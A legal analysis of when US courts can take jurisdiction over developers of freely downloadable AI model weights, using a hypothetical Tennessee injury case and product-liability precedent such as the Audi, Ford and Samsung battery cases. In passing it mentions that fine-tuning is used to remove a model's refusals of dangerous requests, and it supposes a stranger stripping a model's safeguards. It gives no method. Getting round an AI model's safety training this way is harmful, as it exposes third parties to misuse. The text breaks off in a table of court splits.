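# How courts could reach developers of open-weight AI models: personal jurisdiction over freely downloadable software

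## What an open-weight release is, and when a court has power over the developer

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own computer. Personal jurisdiction is a court's power to bind a particular defendant by its judgment. Jurisdiction over a model's developer comes into question when someone uses a downloaded model to hurt a person in a place where the developer has no office, staff or customers, and that person sues the developer in a local court. American courts have spent about eighty years working out when a distant company must answer such a suit, mostly in cases about physical goods, publications and websites. They have decided very little about model weights so far, although plaintiffs have already sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in California and England.

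### What a developer releases, and where it goes

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defines a model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. The weights are the numbers inside that function. Training adjusts them until the outputs are good, and the final numbers are stored in ordinary files. Anyone with the files, suitable software and a large enough computer can run the model. But with a service like ChatGPT, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and handles every request there.

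A current example is Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the files total a little over 800 gigabytes and just fit in the two computers' combined memory. Meta put the weights on four hosting services: Hugging Face, Amazon SageMaker AI, Google Cloud Model Garden and Microsoft Foundry. Seven other companies, including Groq and Together AI, run the model on their own machines and offer it over the internet. Meta also recommends a tool for training the model further and invites people to use Hugging Face's forums to show what they have built.

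After a developer releases a model's weights, others soon post altered copies, called derivative models. One example is Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*. Unsloth, which repackages other developers' models, converted Meta's weights into a different file format, in compressed versions that need less memory, and posted them on Hugging Face under its own name with Meta's licence attached. One typed command downloads the files from Unsloth's page and starts the model, so a user may never look at Meta's page.

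Unsloth's changes are fairly mechanical. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples that the new trainer picks, can change how a model behaves, and people use it to remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that a person can fine-tune a model without knowing how it was built, and that its builders need not know how or why anyone will fine-tune it. Fine-tuning happens on a very large scale. Hugging Face alone has more than 3 million public models, and Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's latest figures.

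### What the developer can see and stop afterwards

Hugging Face gives developers limited information about who downloads their models. Its *Models Download Stats* explains that the service counts downloads from requests to its servers for certain files, so the total measures requests rather than people. Its *Publisher Analytics* adds that the figures include repeat downloads by the same user, so a company whose test system fetches a model every night could add hundreds to the total in a year. The standard export gives a developer a daily count for each model but no locations. To learn where requests came from, the developer has to buy an add-on to the most expensive plan. The add-on provides a log showing each request's country, its region or city, and a scrambled identifier in place of a name.

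Those logs cover only the developer's own pages. Requests for Unsloth's version go to Unsloth's page, and a person who runs the weights at home doesn't have to send any data to anyone.

The developer can delete its own page and complain to a hosting service about copies that break its licence, but it cannot recall files that people already have. In early 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and the weights appeared on a public file-sharing network about a week later. The developer's main remaining means of control is the licence, which is weak. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Only 106 of them, or 21.2 percent, came with an acceptable-use policy, a list of things users must not do.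 Of the 500, 61.4 percent carried permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow anyone to alter the model and pass it on. Chae and colleagues think a use policy added to such a licence has little legal force. They also doubt that American courts would hold downloaders to terms that can be read only by following a link, and they note that developers often have no practical way to detect misuse.

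The developer has much more control before release than after it. It decides whether to publish the weights, how much safety training to do, which hosting service to use, and whether downloaders must give their details first. These decisions matter because personal jurisdiction depends mostly on the defendant's own acts.

### The Tennessee case

In a hypothetical case, an Oregon company trains a model and uploads the weights to a hosting service run from New York for anyone to download free. The model reaches 500,000 downloads, about 9,000 of them from Tennessee. A stranger in Germany removes the model's safeguards and uploads the altered copy. A Tennessee man downloads that copy and uses it to harm his neighbour, who sues the Oregon company in Tennessee.

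The neighbour faces three separate questions: whether the Tennessee court has power over the company, whose law applies to the dispute, and whether the company is liable under that law. People debating AI liability in public tend to confuse these questions.

Tennessee law would probably govern this dispute, because since *Hataway v. McKinley* (1992) Tennessee courts have normally applied the law of the place of injury unless another state has a more significant relationship to the case. An Oregon court would probably apply Tennessee law too, since judges often apply other states' law. But the fact that a state's law fits a dispute does not give its courts power over a particular defendant, as the US Supreme Court made clear in *Hanson v. Denckla* (1958). In that case, a woman had set up a trust with a Delaware trust company and later moved to Florida, where she died and her family fought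 over the money. Although Florida was plainly the centre of the quarrel, the Court held that Florida's courts could not bind the Delaware company.

Liability is a separate question from whether a court has power over the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that, while there is little regulation, the common law of torts will largely govern harm from such models, and he defends negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, as the main basis for liability. Free-speech defences, defences under Section 230 (the 1996 federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post) and the argument that a developer owes no duty of care to someone harmed by a stranger all concern liability. A company with an excellent defence might still have to go to Tennessee to present it, while a careless company might have its case dismissed in Tennessee for lack of jurisdiction and then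 lose in Oregon.

### How a court gets power over a distant company

Oregon's courts have general jurisdiction over the Oregon company, so they can hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place. Under *Goodyear v. Brown* (2011) and *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), a corporation is subject to general jurisdiction only where it is "at home", which nearly always means the state where it incorporated and the state where it has its main office. If the company incorporated in Delaware, as many start-ups do, the neighbour could sue there as well. Some states also treat a company's registration to do business as consent to suit on any claim, and in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania do so. A firm that only uploads files has little reason to register outside its home states.

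If none of that applies, the neighbour needs specific jurisdiction, the power to hear only claims connected with what the defendant did in or towards the forum state (the state whose court is to hear the case). The modern law begins with *International Shoe Co. v. Washington* (1945). International Shoe had its main office in St. Louis and no office or stock of goods in the state of Washington, but between eleven and thirteen of its salesmen lived there. They carried single shoes as samples, sent customers' orders back to St. Louis, and together earned more than $31,000 a year in commissions. Washington wanted the company to pay into the state's unemployment fund, and the company replied that it was not present in the state. This was a serious answer, because older case law tied a court's power to its territory. The Supreme Court ruled for Washington, holding that a state may bind an absent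 company that has "minimum contacts" with the state, such that the suit does not offend "traditional notions of fair play and substantial justice". It reasoned that a company that enjoys the benefits and protection of a state's laws takes on obligations connected with what it does there.

The Constitution sets the outer limit on a court's power, but the court also needs legislative authority, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *How To Find Personal Jurisdiction Over Foreign Website Operators* explains. State courts get that authority from a long-arm statute, a law that defines when they may reach defendants outside the state. Tennessee's and California's extend as far as the Constitution allows, so only the constitutional question remains. New York's is narrower. When an act elsewhere causes injury in New York, the plaintiff must also show something like regular business in the state, or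 substantial revenue from the state or from interstate or international trade. A hobbyist who gives weights away could defeat a New York suit on the statute alone. Federal courts usually borrow the long-arm statute of the state where they sit, though a separate federal rule covers some foreign defendants.

The constitutional question has since settled into three parts.

The first requirement is purposeful availment, meaning that the defendant deliberately sought the benefits of acting in the forum state. The phrase comes from *Hanson*, as does the rule that what other people do on their own initiative does not count as the defendant's contact. For torts, some courts prefer to look for purposeful direction, meaning that the defendant aimed its conduct at the state. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires an intentional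 act, expressly aimed at the forum, that caused harm the defendant knew was likely to occur there. This is a form of the effects test from *Calder v. Jones* (1984), a Supreme Court libel case. Tennessee is in the Sixth Circuit, whose three-part test dates from 1968 and uses the term availment.

Relatedness, the next requirement, means the claim must arise out of or relate to those contacts. The claim in International Shoe easily met it, because the state was seeking contributions on the pay of the salesmen whose work was the company's contact with the state.

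The last part of the test is reasonableness. Transnational Litigation Blog notes that the Supreme Court has stopped mentioning its reasonableness factors in recent opinions, while the Ninth Circuit still applies seven, including the burden on the defendant, the forum state's interest in the dispute, the plaintiff's interest in convenient relief, the most efficient way to resolve the dispute and the existence of another forum. Once a plaintiff has satisfied the other two parts, the defendant must make a compelling case that being sued there would be unfair, and few American companies manage it. In the Tennessee case, efficiency favours the neighbour. The man who did the harm lives in Tennessee, and an Oregon court almost certainly has no power over him, so sending the company's part of the case to Oregon would mean two trials about one injury.

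### Sued in Tennessee, with an office in Oregon

The Oregon company can appear and ask the court to dismiss the case for lack of personal jurisdiction. In federal court it must do this in its first response or lose the objection. The judge usually decides on written statements, and at that stage the neighbour needs only evidence that would support jurisdiction if believed. The judge may also let the neighbour demand documents about jurisdiction, which here would include any download logs the company bought, records of any Tennessee customers, and any emails that mention the state.

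If the motion succeeds, the neighbour can sue again in Oregon, provided there is still time. Under a uniform act that Oregon has adopted, a court that applies another state's law also applies that state's time limit, and Tennessee ordinarily allows one year for personal injuries. A dismissal can therefore end the claim, although a federal judge can avoid this by transferring the case instead. If the motion fails, the company will usually have to defend the whole lawsuit in Tennessee before it can appeal on jurisdiction.

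If the company instead does not appear, the Tennessee court will probably enter a default judgment against it, and the neighbour will take that judgment to Oregon to collect. The Constitution requires Oregon's courts to honour the judgment unless the Tennessee court lacked jurisdiction. The company can raise only that objection, and if it loses, it can no longer argue that it was careful, that the First Amendment protects it, or that the damages are excessive. Not appearing is therefore a bad choice for a firm with a bank account in Portland, but a developer with no assets in the United States has much less to fear from a default judgment.

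### Which of the facts count

An injury in Tennessee gives the state an interest in the dispute and probably determines whose law applies, but it does not by itself give Tennessee's courts power over the developer. The developer's own conduct must connect it to the state itself. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), a police officer at an Atlanta airport seized cash from two travellers with homes in Nevada. The Supreme Court held that Nevada's courts had no power over him, even though the travellers felt the loss there.

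Charging nothing for the weights helps the company, because revenue from Tennessee would be the easiest proof that it sought the state's benefits, but it doesn't settle the question. Developers who give weights away often sell something alongside them, such as hosted access, support or a commercial licence. Meta releases Muse Spark Open under what it calls "limited commercial terms", which let many developers, but not all, use it without paying. A court would want to know what else the Oregon company sells and whether anyone in Tennessee buys it.

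The 9,000 Tennessee downloads make up 1.8 percent of the total. Tennessee has about 2 percent of the US population, so if most of the downloads were American, this is roughly the share a developer would get without ever thinking about Tennessee. *Doe v. WebGroup Czech Republic* (2024), which Transnational Litigation Blog analyses, gives some guidance on how much weight such numbers carry. The case concerned two Czech companies whose pornography websites drew 12 to 19 percent of their traffic from the United States. For the Ninth Circuit, the deciding factor was that the companies had contracted with American delivery networks to get videos to American viewers faster. The traffic then confirmed that they were seeking that audience. The judges gave no weight to the companies' use of Google and PayPal, because they used those services in the same way worldwide.

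On that reasoning, the New York hosting service looks more like PayPal than like the delivery network. It serves Tennessee the same way it serves everywhere else, and the Oregon company requested no special service there. The neighbour's better argument may be the stream-of-commerce theory, under which plaintiffs can sue a maker where its product arrives through ordinary distribution by others. Hosting services are among the most ordinary ways to distribute weights, but whether a free file counts as a product in commerce is open to dispute.

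The stranger in Germany is the biggest problem for the neighbour's case, for two reasons. First, under *Hanson* the acts of third parties do not count as the defendant's contacts, and the company neither knew the stranger nor asked for the altered copy. The neighbour can answer that the company authorised the copy, because by using a permissive licence it invited everyone to alter and republish the model. Second, the Tennessee man took his copy from the stranger's upload, so his download is not among the 9,000. Those downloads are the company's only visible connection with Tennessee, and the neighbour's claim did not arise out of any of them. The neighbour would have to argue that the claim "relates to" them because they spread the same underlying model in the same state. If the man had downloaded the original and removed the safeguards himself, this second problem would mostly disappear,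 and the argument would be about whether the company aimed at Tennessee and whether jurisdiction there would be fair.

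## Goods that reach a state through other people: from an Audi in Oklahoma to Ford in Montana

The stream-of-commerce theory, the Tennessee neighbour's most promising argument, began as a remark in a case that an injured family lost. In 1976 Harry and Kay Robinson bought a new Audi from Seaway, a dealer in Massena, New York. The next year, as the family was moving to Arizona, another car hit the Audi from behind in Oklahoma. The Audi caught fire, severely burning Kay and two of her children. The family sued in Oklahoma, blaming the design of the fuel system. They named Audi, its American importer, Seaway, and World-Wide Volkswagen, a distributor that supplied dealers in New York, New Jersey and Connecticut.

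Only the dealer and the distributor challenged jurisdiction in the US Supreme Court. In *World-Wide Volkswagen v. Woodson* (1980), the Court held 6–3 that Oklahoma courts had no jurisdiction over them. Neither company sold or advertised anything in Oklahoma, and as far as anyone had shown, the Robinsons' car was the only one they had sold that ever entered the state. The Robinsons argued that cars are made to travel, so a dealer can foresee an accident in any state. Justice White replied for the majority that, by this reasoning, a soft-drink seller in Florida could be sued in Alaska over an injury there. Jurisdiction depends instead on whether the defendant's own dealings with a state should lead it to expect a lawsuit there.

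White then contrasted this with a maker or distributor that tries to serve a state's market, directly or indirectly. If its defective product injures someone there, that state may hear the case. He added that a state does not exceed its powers over a company that "delivers its products into the stream of commerce" expecting consumers in the state to buy them. The Court did not need this passage to decide the Robinsons' case, so it is dictum, which does not bind later courts. Lawyers have argued over it ever since. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed for Audi in a much later case, Parrish, Vargas and colleagues (2025) blame the passage for nearly half a century of confusion.

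### Two versions, and no majority for either

The Court returned to the passage in *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987). A motorcyclist had crashed on a California highway, and his wife had died. He blamed a sudden loss of air in the rear tyre and sued Cheng Shin, the Taiwanese maker of its inner tube. Cheng Shin then demanded payment from Asahi, the Japanese maker of the tube's valve. Asahi sold Cheng Shin at least 100,000 valves a year, all outside the United States, and knew that some of them ended up in California.

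Every justice ruled for Asahi, nearly all of them because it was unfair to make the company defend the suit in California. They split on purposeful availment. Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices, thought that a maker's awareness that its goods will reach a state is not enough. She wanted "additional conduct" showing that the maker meant to serve that state's market, such as designing the product for the state, advertising there, setting up a regular way of advising customers there, or selling through a distributor who has agreed to act as the maker's sales agent there. Lawyers call this test "stream of commerce plus". Justice Brennan, also writing for four, took the "pure" stream-of-commerce view that a maker who knows its product is regularly on sale in a state benefits from that state's economy and laws, and cannot be surprised by a suit there. Justice Stevens saw no need to decide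 the question, though he leaned towards finding availment in sales of that size over several years.

The Court had another chance to settle the question in *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011). A metal-shearing machine had cut four fingers off Robert Nicastro's right hand at a New Jersey scrap business. J. McIntyre made the machine in England and sold it through an independent distributor in Ohio. J. McIntyre's staff attended trade shows in several American cities, but never in New Jersey, and at most four of its machines had reached the state.

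New Jersey's courts thought that was enough, but the Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy, writing for four of the six, reasoned that J. McIntyre had targeted the United States but not New Jersey, and that each state's power needs its own justification. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the three dissenters, replied that a company that hires a distributor to sell wherever it can in America has targeted every state where its machines are sold. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Alito, decided the case on the narrow ground that one sale is not a regular flow of goods under any earlier opinion. He declined to announce a rule because he disliked the consequences of both proposed rules. He asked what Kennedy's targeting test would mean for a company that sells to the whole world from its website or through an intermediary such as Amazon. He also thought New Jersey's broader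 rule would be unfair to an Appalachian potter if a large distributor resold one of his mugs in Hawaii.

| Case | Maker must target the state | Maker need not target the state | Left the question open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asahi* (1987) | 4 (O'Connor) | 4 (Brennan) | 1 (Stevens) |
| *Nicastro* (2011) | 4 (Kennedy) | 3 (Ginsburg) | 2 (Breyer, Alito) |

When no opinion has five votes, lower courts are supposed to follow the narrowest ground among the justices who agreed on the result. In *Nicastro* that was Breyer's opinion, which only applied the existing cases. So the decision gave courts little reason to abandon whichever version of the stream-of-commerce test they had been using.

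### Pills in California, cars in Montana

The Court has also decided two recent product cases on relatedness, the required link between the claim and the defendant's contacts with the state.

*Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017) concerned Plavix, a blood thinner. Nearly 700 people sued the drug's maker in a California state court, but only 86 of them lived in California. The company, based in New York, had sold about 187 million Plavix pills in California for more than $900 million, so it clearly sought business there. The other 592 plaintiffs had not bought the drug, taken it or been harmed by it in California. Eight justices held that California could not hear their claims, because the company's sales to Californians did not connect the state with patients who bought the pills elsewhere.

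The US Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiffs in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). Markkaya Gullett died near her home in Montana when a tyre on her Ford Explorer failed and the car rolled over. In Minnesota, Adam Bandemer suffered brain damage when an airbag in a friend's Crown Victoria did not open. Dealers had first sold the Explorer in Washington State and the Crown Victoria in North Dakota, and later owners had brought the cars into Montana and Minnesota. Ford admitted that it did substantial business in both states, but argued that this business had not caused the accidents, because it had not designed, built or sold these particular cars there.

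All eight justices who took part rejected that defence. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, relied on the word "or" in "arise out of or relate to", reasoning that a claim can relate to a company's business in a state even if that business did not cause it. Ford advertised, sold and repaired the same two models in both states, and the victims lived and were injured there. Kagan cautioned that "relate to" has real limits, that isolated sales differ from continuous ones, and that the Court was not considering internet transactions. Because Ford had conceded availment, the decision also did not resolve the dispute between the two versions of the stream-of-commerce test.

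### Which version a court uses

Courts now differ on which version of the stream-of-commerce test they apply. Texas Supreme Court Justice Busby, concurring in *BRP-Rotax GmbH & Co. KG v. Sheema Shaik and Touseef Siddiqui* (2025), counts the First, Fourth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits as using the plus version, the Fifth, Seventh and Eighth as using the pure version, and five others as having declined to choose. State courts have made their own choices, which need not match those of the federal courts in the same state.

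The *Rotax* case arose after a light aircraft lost power and crashed on the runway at Addison, Texas, permanently injuring a passenger, Sheema Shaik. Rotax made the engine in Austria and sold it to Kodiak, an independent company in the Bahamas. Kodiak sold it to a firm in Florida, which sold it to the Texas company that installed it. Kodiak's contract covered the United States, Central America and most of South America, and Rotax did not mind where in that territory the engines went.

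On 20 June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court dismissed Rotax from the suit in *BRP-Rotax GmbH & Co. KG v. Sheema Shaik and Touseef Siddiqui*. Justice Young applied the stream-of-commerce-plus test and held that Rotax had to target Texas in particular. About 150 Rotax engines were registered in Texas, and a repair centre there called itself "Texas Rotax", but Young attributed the registrations to the engines' owners and the centre to Kodiak. The plaintiffs also pointed out that someone in Texas had downloaded the engine manual from Rotax's website, but Young gave this no weight because anyone in the world could download it.

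Busby joined that opinion but wrote that a federal court in Texas would surely have kept Rotax in the case. The Fifth Circuit, whose precedents bind those courts, showed how far the pure version reaches in *Ainsworth v. Moffett Engineering* (2013), when it let a Mississippi family sue an Irish forklift maker that sold through one American distributor and had no particular interest in Mississippi. The distributor had sold 203 of the maker's forklifts in the state over about ten years, roughly 1.55 percent of the maker's American sales.

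The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas decided a more recent case, *Bishop v. SZ DJI Technology Co.*, after a replacement drone flew into a boy's face and left him legally blind in one eye. The Chinese companies that designed and built the drone argued that other firms had handled all the American distribution. Judge Jordan ruled that it was enough that the companies could foresee sales in Texas, even if they had taken no action towards the state. Their website listed about 580 Texas shops, so they could hardly deny that they foresaw sales there. But they had also promoted drones at events in Austin and Dallas and might well have lost under the plus version too, so *Ainsworth* is better evidence that foreseeability alone can establish jurisdiction.

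California's courts have also let a suit proceed against a foreign maker with no direct sales in the state. In the California Court of Appeal's *L.W. v. Audi AG* (2025), an Audi Q7 had crushed a child against a garage wall, severely injuring him. Audi sold its cars in Germany to a separate American importer, which alone decided which of them went to California. Audi argued that no volume of sales through that importer could give California jurisdiction over it. The court disagreed. The United States was one of Audi's core markets and received more than 224,000 of its cars in 2019. The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 20 January 2026, as the Washington Legal Foundation reported in *Audi AG v. L.W.* (2026). The refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves both versions in force.

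The plus version does not always protect a foreign maker. After *Rotax*, another Texas appeals court kept a Chinese tyre company in a suit because the company had set up its own distribution system, according to TCJL's *Tyler Court of Appeals Upholds Denial of Chinese Tire Manufacturer's Special Appearance*. The Ninth Circuit, which Busby lists among the courts that use the plus version, ruled against Hyundai and Kia on 14 September 2026. About 200 insurers want the Korean parent companies to repay what the insurers spent on stolen cars that lacked a common anti-theft device. A trial judge had dismissed the parents from the case in 2024 because their American subsidiaries had carried out the business in California, as Bloomberg Law reported in *South Korean Parents for Kia, Hyundai Exit Anti-Theft Litigation* (2024).

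The appeals court looked at who controlled the shipping. Santiago (2026), in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*, reports that the subsidiaries took ownership of the cars in Korea, but the shipping documents listed the parents as the senders. The parents routed more than 70 percent of Hyundai's American shipments and about 77 percent of Kia's through Californian ports. They had also left the anti-theft device out of American cars while fitting it as standard in Canada. The judges treated the shipments and the design choice together as conduct aimed at California, and left the trial judge to decide whether jurisdiction would be reasonable.

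### The Oregon company under each version

The difference matters a great deal to the Oregon company. Under the pure version, its Tennessee downloads would probably be enough for jurisdiction, provided that a download counts as commerce. They make up 1.8 percent of the total, slightly more than Mississippi's share of the forklifts, and a company with half a million downloads can hardly say it expected none in Tennessee.

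Under the plus version the company would probably win. The weights are the same file for everyone, so the company has designed nothing for Tennessee. Documentation in English does not help the neighbour, because the same argument about Rotax's manual failed in Young. An online forum where users ask questions is a way of advising customers, but it is open to the whole world. Both the Sixth Circuit and the Tennessee Supreme Court follow the plus version. In *State v. NV Sumatra Tobacco Trading Co.* (2013), the Tennessee court found no jurisdiction over an Indonesian manufacturer although shops in the state had sold more than eleven million of its cigarettes.

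The neighbour's best answer in a plus state is that a release to the whole world targets every state. The Texas Supreme Court accepted something like this in *State v. Volkswagen* (2023), where German engineers had arranged for altered emissions software to go into cars already on Texas roads. Young explains that decision by the company's control, and says that directing an activity at every state still targets Texas. The case for jurisdiction looks weaker for an upload, because Volkswagen caused changes to cars it knew were in Texas, whereas the Oregon company posted one file in one place for strangers to download.

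In *Rotax*, Young refused to infer that Rotax had targeted every place it had not forbidden. The plaintiffs had argued that Rotax could have kept its engines out of the state, since it had forbidden its distributors to send them to Iran, Iraq and North Korea. The neighbour might likewise argue that the AI developer could have excluded Tennessee and chose not to. Developers do sometimes exclude places. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, for instance, withheld the usual rights from people and companies based in the European Union.

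### Whether a free download is commerce

White's 1980 passage is about goods sold to consumers. Its rationale is that a company that makes money from a state's market, even through others, should answer for the injuries its goods cause there. A student who posts a model for free makes no money from Tennessee. That is the best argument against applying the theory to free weights, and Breyer's worry about the potter, who does sell his work, applies even more strongly to a student who sells nothing.

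The argument that giving software away is not commercial is much less convincing for a company. Firms release weights to attract engineers, get improvements from outsiders and win customers for paid products. Courts in other areas of law have recognised that free software can be commercial. In *Planetary Motion v. Techsplosion* (2001), a trademark case, the Eleventh Circuit held that a programmer had used a name in commerce by giving away an email program online. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a copyright case about software for model railways, the Federal Circuit warned against assuming that an open-source licence involves no economic benefit just because nobody pays. Neither decision concerned jurisdiction, but a court that accepted their reasoning would probably ask what the developer gains from wide use of the model, rather than what it charged for the file.

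The engine manual in *Rotax* is the closest parallel to a weights download in these cases, and it favours the developer, though not conclusively. The manual only accompanied the product that the plaintiffs blamed for the crash, whereas in the Tennessee case the downloaded file would itself be the product. But Young ignored the manual because the person in Texas had acted on their own initiative, and a developer can make the same argument about every download.

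### Whether a hosting service is a distributor

Kodiak bought engines from Rotax, owned them, resold them and had a duty to promote them. A hosting service stores the weights developers upload and sends copies to whoever asks, without buying, owning or reselling them. If the Texas court would not count Kodiak's sales against Rotax, a developer can argue that a New York website with no sales territory and no duty to promote the model connects the developer to Tennessee even less.

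But the hosting service's passive role can also count against the developer. Rotax and Audi both stressed that an independent company had decided where the goods went. No such company stands between the Oregon firm and a person who downloads from its page. The firm chose the service, put the finished file there under its own name, and could remove it or require downloaders to give their details. On this view the page is closer to the developer's own shop than to a distributor. The neighbour could cite the Hyundai and Kia ruling, in which control of the shipping mattered more than when ownership passed. But those companies sent their cars to Californian ports, whereas the Oregon firm sent its file only to New York.

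Breyer's question about Amazon is starting to come up in practice. Law360's *Amazon Buy Might Tie Instant Pot Maker To Burn Suit In Wash* reports that a Washington State judge refused to let the Chinese maker of a pressure cooker out of a burn case. The judge gave the plaintiffs a chance to show that the maker's relationship with Seattle-based Amazon is enough for jurisdiction. A win for them would help plaintiffs suing model developers most in the hosting service's home state, which in the Tennessee case is New York.

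Andrews and Morgan (2025), in *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, side with Audi and want the Supreme Court to drop the stream-of-commerce theory and allow jurisdiction only where a company knowingly causes its product to be distributed directly to the state. They say this rule would work equally well for online purchases, but it would be harder to apply to model weights. Whether a developer knew about the Tennessee downloads would depend on whether it had bought the hosting service's location logs. Andrews and Morgan would treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but declining to buy the logs is hardly deliberate ignorance. The court would also have to decide whether the uploader or the downloader had caused the file to go to Tennessee.

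### Whether a download is like driving a car into the state

The Oregon company would compare itself to the dealer in Massena, arguing that it made its model available in one place and somebody else took it to Tennessee. The comparison is imperfect because the Robinsons had finished buying their car before they left New York. A person who downloads weights at home in Nashville acquires the model there, through the channel the developer picked. That resembles the drone in *Bishop*, which an affiliate of the makers sent directly to the family's house in Texas. The Robinsons' case is closer to that of a man who downloads the weights in Kentucky and moves to Tennessee with the laptop, or who gets a copy from a friend on a portable drive.

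The developer can reply that a seller who posts a parcel reads the address and can refuse the order, whereas software handles each download and no one at the developer decides anything about Tennessee. This is the developer's best point on availment, since *Hanson* requires a deliberate act by the defendant. I doubt it is a complete answer, because the developer set up the automatic process and wanted as many people as possible to use it. But that does not satisfy the plus version, because it does not show that the developer sought users in Tennessee in particular.

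Under *Ford*, how a model reached the state matters much less if its developer does other business there. Suppose the Oregon company also sells hosted access to the same model, advertises it to Tennessee businesses and has staff who help them use it. Like Ford, it would then serve a Tennessee market for the product that did the harm, and the neighbour would not have to prove that this business led to the download. The company would have to argue that paid access and free weights are different products, or that a model is no longer the same product once a stranger has removed its safeguards.

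## Products altered by strangers: the Samsung battery cells

A company that does business in a state can argue that a lawsuit there is unrelated to that business because strangers put its product to a use the company never wanted. South Korean battery makers have argued this in American courts since at least 2021, and ten appellate courts have split five to five on the question.

The 18650 cell is a rechargeable lithium-ion battery, 18 millimetres wide and 65 long, used in packs that power laptops, power tools and electric bicycles. A loose cell looks like an oversized AA battery but holds more energy, and keys or coins touching its exposed ends can make it overheat and explode. Samsung SDI, one of the largest makers, intends its cells only for packs inside other products, but vape shops and online sellers offer them individually for use in e-cigarettes, and some buyers carry them in their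 pockets. By 2018 Samsung faced at least 88 lawsuits over its batteries, according to the petition that James Ethridge's lawyers filed with the US Supreme Court in March 2026.

### Ethridge: a cell from Amazon

Ethridge, who lives in Texas, bought a Samsung cell on Amazon in 2018 for his e-cigarette. A year later it exploded in his pocket at a petrol station and burned him severely. He sued in Texas, and Samsung moved the case to federal court. Samsung admitted that it had sought business in Texas. It sold cells there to manufacturers such as Black & Decker, Dell and Hewlett-Packard, and to firms that mostly assemble them into packs. The only remaining dispute was whether Ethridge's claim was related to that business. The trial judge ruled for Samsung because Ethridge had not shown that his cell came from any of those Texas sales.

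In May 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling by two votes to one. The majority read *Ford* broadly, to mean that a resident injured in a state by a company's product can sue the company there if it sells a significant volume of the same product in that state. It refused to treat manufacturers and consumers in Texas as separate markets. Judge Jones dissented because she saw no link between Samsung's sales to manufacturers and a cell that had reached Ethridge through a channel Samsung neither used nor authorised.

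Samsung asked for a rehearing. Before the panel ruled on the request, the Seventh Circuit decided *Myers v. Samsung SDI* (2025), a nearly identical case from Indiana in which the two sides had gathered evidence about how Samsung chose its customers. A company that wanted the cells had to apply, and Samsung turned it down if it disclosed ties to the e-cigarette industry. The judges concluded that Samsung had never done the kind of business in Indiana that led to the plaintiff's injury, and had tried to prevent it. They considered a hypothetical in which Ford sold Explorers in a state only to police departments, and doubted that a private driver injured in one could rely on those sales to sue Ford there.

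The Fifth Circuit panel then searched its own record and found the same vetting system, in a paragraph Samsung's lawyers had never cited, along with warnings on the company's website and packaging. In *Ethridge v. Samsung SDI Co* (2025), Judge Oldham withdrew his first opinion for the panel and upheld the dismissal. He reasoned that a company may arrange its dealings to reduce its exposure to a state's courts, and that Samsung had done so by limiting its Texas contacts to "approved manufacturers". He expressly left open whether a company has to take precautions as thorough as Samsung's. Ethridge may sue again if he can offer more facts.

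### Peters: a cell from a Minnesota vape shop

Shawn Peters bought an e-cigarette and a Samsung cell from Minnesota vape shops in late 2019. On 7 January 2020, the cell exploded in his front pocket and burned him severely. Samsung had three customers in the state, which it identified in its Supreme Court petition as Toro, Tennant and Polaris. It said it had filled nine orders for them. The three companies put Samsung's packs into garden tools, industrial floor cleaners and golf carts. Samsung shipped about 2.9 million cells in those packs between 2017 and 2022.

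Samsung again conceded availment and contested relatedness, and this time it lost. In *Shawn Peters v. Samsung SDI Co., Ltd*, Judge Bratvold (2025), writing for the Minnesota Court of Appeals, relied heavily on Samsung's supply contracts and its own investigations. The contracts specified Minnesota law and courts, and in at least one of them Samsung acknowledged that buyers might resell the goods for "personal, family, or household use". The investigations had confirmed by 2016 that American vape shops were selling its cells. Bratvold inferred that Samsung expected its cells to reach consumers. Samsung argued that it had served manufacturers and had never sold to people like Peters. Bratvold thought this was the causation argument that Ford had already lost.

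*Peters* is fairly weak authority. The opinion is nonprecedential, much of the evidence is sealed, and at that early stage the court had to accept Peters's evidence as true. Bratvold also cited as persuasive the Fifth Circuit's first opinion in *Ethridge*, which the Fifth Circuit withdrew two months later. The Minnesota Supreme Court nevertheless declined to review *Peters* on 31 December 2025.

The two results are hard to reconcile on sales alone. Samsung sold loose cells in Texas and, by its own account, only sealed packs in Minnesota, so its Texas business was closer to what vapers buy. Rubinstein, Emch and colleagues (2026) fairly made this point for Samsung in *Reply Brief for Petitioner*. The evidence about Samsung's precautions explains the results better. In *Respondent's Brief in Opposition*, Coyle, Bentley and colleagues (2026) told the Supreme Court on Peters's behalf that nothing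 in the Minnesota record showed Samsung taking any step to restrict sales to vapers.

### Whether a maker answers only in the market it chose

| Sided with the injured user | Sided with the battery maker |
|---|---|
| Sixth Circuit (Michigan) | Fifth Circuit (Texas) |
| Texas Supreme Court | Seventh Circuit (Indiana) |
| Mississippi Supreme Court | Ninth Circuit (Hawaii) |
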